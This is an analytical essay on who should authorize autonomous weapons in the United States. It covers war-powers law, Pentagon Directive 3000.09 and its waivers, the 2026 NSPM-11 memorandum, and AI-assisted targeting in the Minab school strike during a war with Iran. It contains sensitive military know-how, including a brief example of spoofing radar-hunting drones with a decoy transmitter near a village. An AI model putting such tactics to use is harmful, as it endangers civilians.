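# Who should authorize machines to kill: legislatures, executives or military commanders

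## Who holds the power to use force, and where a machine enters the chain

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without further human input. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target) that can reportedly complete an attack without an operator. American policy does not forbid such weapons, though many news reports have assumed that it does, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

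A public body has to decide whether a machine may choose what and whom to attack, and something has to hold that body to its decision. The usual candidates are the legislature, the executive and the military commander. In the United States, all three already have a part in any use of force, and authority passes down from one to the next.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, traces public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the troops. It defines a chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority and control. Under that definition, a machine cannot be a link in the chain because it is not an individual, and the last person above it has to answer for what it does. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to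 update Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomous weapons. No new text had become public by early December, so the definitions of January 2023 are the latest available.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Pentagon sorts weapons by what the human operator does. How sophisticated the technology is matters much less.

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Common label |
|---|---|---|
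| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual target or a specific group of targets. The weapon may then track them, time the shot and home in. | Human in the loop |
| Human-supervised | Activates the weapon, watches it, and can stop an attack. The weapon selects the targets. | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon and has no further part. | Human out of the loop |

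A human-supervised weapon, which the Pentagon calls "operator-supervised", is still an autonomous weapon because it attacks unless somebody intervenes. The Pentagon's 2023 wording drops the word "human" before "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as "a person", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

Suppose a commander has 200 cheap, expendable drones. Each carries a receiver and a stored description of the signals that enemy air-defence radars give off. The commander marks out a square 50 kilometres on a side, about the size of Luxembourg, and launches the drones. They search the square and strike whatever radars they find. Nobody approves the individual strikes, which may kill the radar crews.

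These drones are autonomous under the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An operator may give a semi-autonomous weapon a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class of target or a type, such as a model of tank. "Air-defence radars in this box" is a class, so no person has selected any of the radars that the drones go on to destroy. If a satellite had found four radars that morning and an operator had assigned the drones to those four, the same drones would have been semi-autonomous. If they had a working video link and an abort button, they would be human-supervised, although it is doubtful how closely a handful of operators could supervise 200 drones in the air.

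The category also doesn't distinguish how much people delegate to the machine. A box of one square kilometre for ten minutes and a box the size of Luxembourg for three weeks both count as autonomous use, yet the second delegates far more. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposed measuring autonomy by degree, based on how narrowly people specify the target by place, time and description, and how wide a range of actions the weapon can initiate by itself. On this account a weapon has a range of possible autonomy, and acquires a definite degree of it only when somebody activates it with particular instructions. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets before any drone takes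 off.

### Three handoffs and two kinds of decision

Authority changes hands three times before a drone hits a radar. Congress gives it to the President, typically through an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), a statute that permits force without declaring war. The President gives it to commanders through orders that pass through the Secretary of Defense and down the ranks, with rules of engagement that state when and how forces may fire. The commander in the example then leaves part of the decision to the drones, setting the box, the hours and the description of a target while software determines the rest, including which transmitter gets hit and when.

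When Congress authorizes force, it usually gives the President broad discretion. The statutes behind Vietnam, the 1991 Gulf War, Afghanistan and the 2003 Iraq War all left the President to decide whether and when to fight, as the law review article *Delegating War Powers* recounts. The 2002 Iraq statute allowed the President to use force as he "determines to be necessary and appropriate". Sometimes the President acts without authorization from Congress, claiming independent power to use force.

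The handoff to a machine differs in kind from a handoff between people. Congress can summon officials and cut off money, and a President can relieve a general. A commander who receives an order that no longer fits the facts can report back and ask. A drone can do that only as far as its designers provided for it. Under Pentagon policy, a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or get further input from an operator. But that rule covers only the limits the commander thought to set, so it would not help if an unfamiliar civilian radar matched the weapon's stored description of a target.

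These handoffs involve two separate decisions, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A fielding decision approves a type of weapon for service, while a use decision approves sending a fielded weapon into a given operation, at a given place and time. In the example, officials in Washington would have made the fielding decision months or years earlier, using test results and a legal review. The commander makes the use decision with a map and perhaps an hour to consider it.

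Different bodies may be suited to deciding whether to field armed drones and to deciding how to use them. Fielding decisions are slow and general, and they raise questions that outsiders can examine, such as how often the drones mistake one signal for another. A legislature could hold hearings on that, but not on whether the area assigned to the drones on a given day should stop short of a town. Some choices fall in between. A standing rule against launching the drones within ten kilometres of a city governs their use but is general enough for a legislature to write in advance.

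A decision to field a weapon also doesn't settle how autonomous it will be, because the same hardware can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on the procedure for using it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If a commander dropped that step, the Altius would go from semi-autonomous to autonomous with no change to the aircraft. Pentagon policy forbids commanders to do this without fresh approval, but how well that rule restrains them depends on who can waive it.

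### What the Constitution gives to each branch

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to maintain a navy, and to make rules to govern and regulate the forces. Congress cannot fund the army for more than two years at a time. Courts and lawyers have long read the power to declare war as also covering smaller expeditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on Congress's military authority. They have also recognized a limit, which Chief Justice Chase described in his 1866 concurrence in *Ex parte Milligan*. He wrote that Congress may pass any law essential to waging war except one that interferes with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Nobody has found a reliable way to tell a rule that Congress may make for the forces from an interference with a campaign.

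Article II makes the President commander in chief but does not explain what that involves. The companion *Defense Primer* (2025) on the President's authority collects early evidence that points in two directions. In 1788, Alexander Hamilton described the office as supreme command of the forces, with the President acting as "first general and admiral". *Little v. Barreme* (1804) arose from a limited naval conflict with France. Congress had allowed the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, but the President's orders also covered ships coming from them. The Supreme Court held that the orders went beyond the statute and had no effect. The case is a useful precedent for anyone who wants Congress to regulate drones, because the statute limited which ships the navy could seize during a conflict.

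The *Prize Cases* (1863) favour the President. Lincoln had blockaded southern ports while Congress was out of session, and the Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four, reasoning that a President whose country is under attack must respond without waiting for legislation. Few people dispute that a President may repel sudden attacks, but they disagree about how much further he may go. Presidents since Truman have claimed much broader powers. In 2018, Justice Department lawyers advised that President Trump could strike Syrian government targets without Congress's approval because the fighting would fall short of "a war in the constitutional sense". Congress can counter such claims with the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which sets a sixty-day limit on hostilities it has not authorized.

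When the two branches collide, American lawyers turn to a case about steel. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that a President could not take private property without authority from Congress or the Constitution, as the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* summarizes the holding in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The lasting part was a separate opinion. Justice Robert Jackson, in the *Youngstown* concurrence, sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them:

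- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. Presidential power is then at its maximum, because it includes everything Congress can delegate as well as the President's own powers.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The President has only independent powers to rely on, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have a claim. Silence from Congress can in practice invite the President to act.
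- Congress has forbidden the act, expressly or by implication. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

The Supreme Court still uses this scheme. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which the Albany Law Review article *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power* examines, the Court set out all three categories and decided the case under the third, because the President was acting against a statute. The President still won, so a prohibition from Congress is strong but can fail.

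The 200 drones fall, for now, in the zone of twilight, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the President power. In 2016 no statute governed the research, development or deployment of autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service described the Pentagon's directive as national policy by default. The provisions it listed in March 2026 require the Pentagon to report to Congress on the weapons and on changes to the directive, but neither permit nor forbid the weapons. If Congress banned the fielding of radar-hunting drones, the President's power would be at its lowest ebb, and the ban would look like an ordinary rule for the armed forces. If Congress banned them from one area for one week, the President could cite Chase's statement that Congress may not interfere with the conduct of campaigns. The standing rule about cities would be the hard case, though *Little v. Barreme*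 supports Congress. How freely Congress may hand such choices to the President is a separate question. Courts ask whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the person who receives the power.

### The case for each body

The case for the legislature begins with consent, because a decision to let machines kill in the country's name commits everyone in it, and a legislature represents the whole electorate. Its members also have to argue and vote in public, and a statute outlasts the government that passed it, whereas in NSPM-11 a President ordered new weapons rules on a 90-day deadline. The framers of the Constitution held similar views about war. James Wilson counted war and peace among powers "of a Legislative nature", and Elbridge Gerry professed surprise at hearing, in a republic, "a motion to empower the Executive alone to declare war". However, they were talking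 about starting wars, and *Delegating War Powers* finds that they barely considered whether Congress could delegate that power. Congress has since delegated it in very broad terms, and legislators who let a President choose which wars to fight may be no stricter about which weapons to use.

Supporters of the executive argue that force needs speed, secrecy and a single decision-maker. Enemy radars move, and a debate about striking them would warn the enemy to move them. They add that the President can weigh a strike against diplomacy and the rest of the war, which no committee or local commander is in a position to do, and that voters know whom to blame if it goes wrong. Speed is a strong reason to let the President decide when to use a weapon, particularly in defence, but a much weaker reason to let the President decide whether to field it, since that choice can take years. Elections also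 provide accountability only if voters know the rules, and NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex. A second-term President will not face the voters again.

The argument for giving commanders this authority is that the officer who launches the drones is the person in the chain most likely to know that an airport lies inside the box or that the receivers malfunctioned in last month's exercise. That officer is also personally answerable. Congress's criminal code for the military applies to service members anywhere in the world, but no such code applies to a senator who votes for a war. NATO's principles also call for "clear human responsibility", according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. But an officer whose pilots will die if the radars survive the night has a strong reason to draw the box too large. Personal responsibility also weakens as the machine does more. In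 a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, so the drones search for them one by one. If their attacks then violate the laws of war, it is unclear whether anyone could hold the commander who approved the original target responsible, or on what legal theory.

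## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons: the executive as its own authorizer

No statute permits or bans the 200 radar-hunting drones, so the Pentagon would judge them by its own rules. Directive 3000.09 is an internal order, which binds the armed services and defence agencies because their superiors issued it. Ash Carter signed the original in November 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, and Kathleen Hicks signed the current version from the same post in January 2023. Congress voted on neither. The directive is meant to reduce the chance of "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to hit. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 rewrite lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous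 weapons.

### What the directive covers and what it leaves out

The Department of Defense's rules cover autonomous weapons from design to use in combat, whether the force is lethal or non-lethal. They apply to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. They do not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

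The directive excludes mines, even though a mine kills whoever sets it off and nobody chooses the victim, because separate rules govern them. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 rewrite, gave a similar reason for excluding cyber tools, telling DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered them and that the 2012 text had excluded them too. The exclusion for systems that are not weapons may matter most now. Software that picks out targets and passes them to a human staff launches nothing itself, so the Pentagon can treat it as outside the directive.

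Weapons inside the directive all have to meet its design and testing rules, but many of them skip senior review, the approval by top officials that the rest need. There are four exemptions:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode.
- Human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people in them against sudden or massed attack, provided the weapons select equipment ("materiel") as targets.
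- Human-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again by selecting equipment as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The defensive exemptions exist because a crew facing a volley of missiles has no time to approve each shot. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) exempted supervised weapons only when they defended staffed bases or crewed platforms. The 2023 version widened the exemptions to cover the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and allowed the defending weapon to be elsewhere on a network. Limiting targets to equipment also protects people less than it seems to, because a crewed aircraft counts as equipment and its pilot may die in the attack.

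An exempt weapon still goes through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process. Officials are supposed to record why it is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

### Two rounds of approval

Any other autonomous weapon needs three senior officials to approve it, twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to things that are not targets. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
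| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, engineers can reprogram it quickly, operators have adequate training, and lawyers have finished their review. |

If the review does not end in approval, the flowchart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." The Senate confirms all four of these officials, but Congress has no say in their decisions.

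Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so a service can build and test early versions before it needs senior approval. The directive is stricter about fielding, which it defines as any operational use, even of a prototype. A service therefore cannot avoid approval for a weapon it sends to war by calling it an experiment.

An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group prepares the reviews. It includes lawyers, AI specialists, the Pentagon's operational testers and officers from the Joint Staff. Every member is a government employee or serves in the military, and the group advises but does not vote. If a service asks, the group will also advise on whether a weapon needs senior review. The service that wants the weapon is responsible for submitting it, which helps explain why Human Rights Watch asked for clarity about who determines when a review is required.

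The testing rules are the most detailed part of the text. Developers have to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. For the drones, that would mean an enemy who switches radars off, moves them or puts out decoys. Testers have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it with new data. Changes made after the first round of operational testing need further tests to confirm that the safety features still work.

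However, the directive contains no minimum thresholds for reliability. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on them. Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence", and the glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk to "acceptable levels", not necessarily the lowest possible, while still achieving the mission. Omitting thresholds is defensible in a policy that has to cover both ship defences and small drones, but it means that outsiders cannot use the text to work out how many airport radars the drones may mistake for missile batteries before they fail testing.

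### The radar-hunting drones under review

The drones are armed munitions that select their own targets, so the directive applies, and none of its exclusions or exemptions covers them. "Air-defence radars in this box" is a class of target, so the drones are not semi-autonomous. They are also not defensive, because they search 2,500 square kilometres for things to attack. Adding a working abort button would not exempt them, because supervision is grounds for exemption only in defence. If the drones jammed the radars instead of destroying them, they would be exempt even without supervision.

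The service that wants the drones would therefore need both rounds of approval. In the first, the three officials would have to be convinced that the drones would stop at the edge of the box and at the end of the set period, and that the targeting software took account of civilian radars. In the second, they would want test results. A later software update that added ship radars to the list of targets could require both rounds again, because a variant needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the approved version.

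An impatient service could instead present the same drones as semi-autonomous weapons that will attack only particular radars assigned by an operator. The exemption depends on how the service intends to use the weapon, so it could field the drones without senior review even if their hardware could do much more. If war then broke out and the satellites lost track of the radars, the commander might want to let the drones find and attack radars anywhere in the box. The directive forbids this without fresh approval, and a full review could take longer than the commander can wait.

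At that point any of the four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the Deputy Secretary to explain the decision publicly. The waiver lifts only the senior review. The duties to test the weapon, obtain a legal review and design for human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive and remain in force, but the officials who would have checked on them during the senior review no longer have to.

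### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, exempt or not, must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define the phrase, but judgment over the use of force is a looser requirement than control over the weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains it as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with no need for manual control. A commander who studies the map and sets the area and hours of an attack has exercised this kind of judgment, even though software will choose each radar to strike.

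The vagueness is deliberate. The US Mission to the United Nations said so in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment changes with the environment, according to Just Security. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the US government called "appropriate" "a flexible term". It wrote that no fixed level of judgment suits every context, and that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

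This flexibility makes sense. A crew defending a ship in open water and a patrol in a crowded town need different amounts of human involvement, and one rule for both would be either too strict for the ship or too lax for the town. "Meaningful human control", a phrase common in the international debate, is just as ambiguous, according to Just Security. But a flexible standard cannot rule out a weapon by itself. A box of one square kilometre for ten minutes might be appropriate, and so might a box the size of Luxembourg for three weeks. Three officials decide, and they do not have to publish their opinion.

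The Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe that American policy does, and some officials encourage the belief. The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further input from an operator. Yet in June 2026 a Defense Department official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, defended the policy by saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". Horowitz was more accurate when the 2023 version came out, telling reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). That includes autonomous weapons designed to attack people, though these cannot use the exemptions.

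No service may field an offensive, fully autonomous weapon until the officials approve it or the Deputy Secretary waives the review. In that sense, Just Security is right that, under the directive, the US military does not currently authorize the deployment of any such weapon. This is not a ban, because a decision inside the Pentagon could quickly change it.

### What is known about the reviews

Almost nothing is public about how officials have used this power. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. On January 30, 2023, five days after the new version took effect, a Pentagon official briefed civil society groups on it. The official was asked whether any weapon had been through the process, a question that a yes or no could have answered without identifying one. The official declined to comment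 "on individual weapons systems", Human Rights Watch reported.

The silence has several possible explanations. The services may not have asked for offensive autonomous weapons, or may have found that the exemptions covered what they wanted. An unclear procedure may have put them off, or reviews may have taken place in secret. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed such weapons, and of no Pentagon statement that it had not. It pointed to projects that might eventually produce them, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis. Statutes now require the Pentagon to tell Congress about deployments and waivers, which may help legislators but does little to inform the public.

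Observers also disagree about whether the 2023 rewrite made approval harder or easier to get. The experts whom Breaking Defense consulted found the new version helpful because it turned an "amorphous" review into a procedure that officials could carry out. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the Pentagon had designed the changes to make it easier to bring such weapons into the arsenal. Human Rights Watch called the result an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. These views are closer than they sound, because a clear procedure improves administration and also makes approval easier to get.

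### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued NSPM-11, which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. It also required a review every year after that. CSIS observed that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision.

The update has to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but it also has to fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The White House did not indicate whether a review by three senior officials counts as deliberate adoption or as an unnecessary barrier, so the Pentagon will decide.

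The chain-of-command language may have been written with suppliers in mind more than machines. Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, both linked the memorandum to the administration's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had tried to limit what the military did with its models (both quoted in Freedberg 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). On this reading, the phrase mainly warns companies not to interfere with military decisions, rather than guaranteeing that a person is responsible for every attack.

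Another term in the memorandum could restrict weapons more. It requires the AI that the military adopts to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. If the Pentagon copied that requirement into the directive and applied it literally, AI drones that nobody can watch or recall would probably not meet it. Drones that only compare radio signals with a stored list might not count as AI.

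A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with six questions to answer by June 26. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update would weaken testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether it regularly briefed allies about autonomous weapons on or passing through their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that works on such weapons, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

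The letter's most original argument is that an accident with an autonomous weapon could lead an ally to restrict American access to its airfields or airspace. An adversary who understood this would have a reason to cause such an accident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into killing the wrong people. For example, an enemy could lure a radar-hunting drone by putting a transmitter that imitates a military radar beside a village. The directive already requires testing against adversaries, but a shorter test programme would give engineers less time to find such tricks. Gallego told NOTUS the following week, before his deadline had passed, that he had not heard back.

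Other critics saw the definitions as the main problem. Just Security argued that the Pentagon should state how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group". One tank formation qualifies and "any armored vehicle" apparently does not, but the boundary between them is unclear, and it determines whether a weapon needs senior review. Just Security also noted that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so a loose definition would encourage them to call a weapon semi-autonomous.

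In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio link and use onboard vision to identify and prioritize targets. Under the American rules, such drones would probably be semi-autonomous because a person had chosen what to hit. They would count as autonomous if the software could switch to an aircraft that no operator had selected.

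CSIS would go further and bring targeting software under the definition. A single Ukrainian or Russian drone strike now typically takes three to six people, and CSIS expects software to take over more of their work, including assigning targets. If a command program chose the radars and sent each drone to fixed coordinates, reviewers who examined only the drones would see simple munitions following instructions.

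The Pentagon could answer that the directive already covers such a program. The directive takes its definition of a weapon system from the department's dictionary, which counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the system, and software that directs a drone arguably qualifies. But that argument leaves the question to the Pentagon's own interpretation, which is a good reason to settle it in the directive's text. The CSIS proposal, however, would cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a great deal of ordinary planning software. Three senior officials could not review every update to all of it, so such a broad definition might produce long delays or routine waivers. Delays would conflict with CSIS's own argument that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy now because Russia is already learning from weapons in the field.

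The Pentagon had published no revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so nobody outside the government can tell what has changed, if anything. The revision may be late, or the department may have issued it without making it public. Officials cleared the 2023 version for release, but they don't have to release the next one. Outsiders can't use the memorandum to force publication, because it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

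Meanwhile the Pentagon has kept changing other rules by memo. In November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). That month the team setting up a planned Autonomous Warfare Command wrote that if Congress did not pass the legislation the team wanted, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo Vincent obtained (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

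### Rules that their author can change

The directive has strengths. Few legislators would be able or want to write its rule that testers must examine each new operating state of a weapon's software. The people who review weapons include testers and experts in the law of war. The Pentagon also had a policy on autonomy in 2012, long before most legislatures had considered the subject. An internal rule can keep up with the technology when a statute may not. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be outdated within six months.

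Internal rules also bind the subordinates of those who make them. A colonel who gave the drones an unapproved task would be disobeying orders and could lose their career. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might kill their own side. Their incentive to protect foreign civilians is weaker, although Gallego's point about bases is a selfish reason for the Pentagon to care about them too.

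The rules bind the top of the department much less. The Deputy Secretary, whose office issued the directive, can also waive its central requirement. The three officials in a review can check one another, but all answer to the same defense secretary and President. If the secretary wants the drones, an under secretary who refuses to approve them can be overruled by a waiver or replaced.

Reinterpretation leaves less evidence than a waiver. Without changing the directive's text, officials could read "specific target group" more broadly, find that an upgrade does not "substantially differ" from the approved weapon, or accept a service's account of how it "intends" to use the drones. Because the Pentagon does not discuss individual weapons, outsiders would have trouble noticing.

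The Pentagon can avoid the directive's requirements most completely by rewriting them, which takes only a signature. The 2023 version widened the defensive exemptions without a vote in Congress. The next version could also exempt attacks on radars, and Congress would have to pass a law to reverse that, probably over a veto.

These weaknesses affect some parts of the directive more than others. The testing rules benefit from frequent revision, and Congress would gain little by fixing them in law. The case for a statute is much stronger for the human judgment requirement, the waiver conditions and the list of exemptions, because these limit the officials themselves. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, argued that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decision-makers into law. But if a statute only repeated "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon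 would still decide what was appropriate.

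## What commanders decide: targeting software in the Iran war and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The case for leaving decisions about use to commanders is that they know the situation best and answer personally for the result. The war on Iran tested both claims. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026 (whether the President needed Congress's permission is a separate dispute). Within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the AI-enabled Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). After a month the total was 13,000.

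### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven, which the American company Palantir supplies, combines satellite imagery and other intelligence to help analysts pick out sites that may be worth attacking. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly.

People still approve the strikes. American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists:

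1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targets.
2. Staff develop and rank targets, which includes confirming that each one is a lawful military objective.
3. Planners work out which weapons would suit each target.
4. The commander decides what to strike and assigns forces.
5. Units plan and carry out the missions.
6. Analysts assess the results.

Maven contributes mainly to the second phase, but it shortens the whole sequence. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command. Target vetting, a further check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

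A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that exaggerates the rush, because many officers work in parallel and planning for the attack had taken weeks. The steps staff left out to keep up the pace are better evidence of it, and the strike on a school in the southern city of Minab has produced the most information about such omissions.

### The school in Minab

The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site had once been part of their base. A fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated the site from the base. By 2026 the building was a girls' elementary school with a sports field painted on the asphalt. At least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit it during lessons on the first morning of the war. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while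 Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. By March 11 a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, the Times reported. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target.

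Accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake. In March, officials told the Times that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Later reporting pointed to the databases. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official targeting database, according to press reports cited in a letter to the Pentagon by 25 Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026). Reviewers looked at the site several more times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

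CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior officers, in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war, bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. The sources said the officers did so for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings appeared in the platform on which staff develop targets and told users to verify old intelligence again.

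In September a Bloomberg investigation, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry, added staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI to the list of causes. The headline of Erfan's newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), goes well beyond that finding, since AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon had published nothing. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

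Palantir's denial could be true even if Maven contributed to the strike, because software that passes on a wrong label as designed has not malfunctioned. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven carried the old label into the strike plan with "a false aura of analytical confidence", but nobody has shown publicly that this happened.

The more important disagreement is about what the commanders knew. If the 2019 note never reached the targeting database, they had no easy way to learn that the building was a school. But if CNN's sources are right, they knew much of their information was old and went ahead anyway, so the failure lay in their own judgment.

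Defense Secretary Hegseth had earlier cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). Those teams might have helped, because they work with commanders to check that targets are military and to draw up no-strike lists that include schools. A 2019 law had directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, but it did not prevent the cut.

### An inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

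The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). By early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The 25 senators then gave the Pentagon a week to hand over the unredacted report. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By November 26, the Pentagon had still not released it.

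Central Command has also restricted access to evidence within the military. One of Cohen's sources said it "locked down" interviews with the people involved in the strike, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used them to avoid repeating the mistake. By early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the intelligence on a strike. One official told Cohen that the independent inquiry replaced this stage, but another source saw its omission as an effort at damage control. A year earlier, the agency's full assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted the President's claims, and the agency's director later lost the job.

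Whichever explanation is right, the command whose decisions are under investigation has held the report since April. Commanders' personal responsibility means little to the public or Congress if neither can find out what the commanders did.

### Why software that recommends targets escapes the rules

Most rules on autonomous weapons would not cover the Minab strike. A Tomahawk aimed at a building is not autonomous, because people choose the coordinates and the missile flies to them. Maven attacks nothing, so the Pentagon can treat it, like other targeting software, as outside its directive. Even a complete ban on weapons that attack without human approval would leave Maven alone, since a person approves every strike. (A House proposal would extend the rules to mission planning.)

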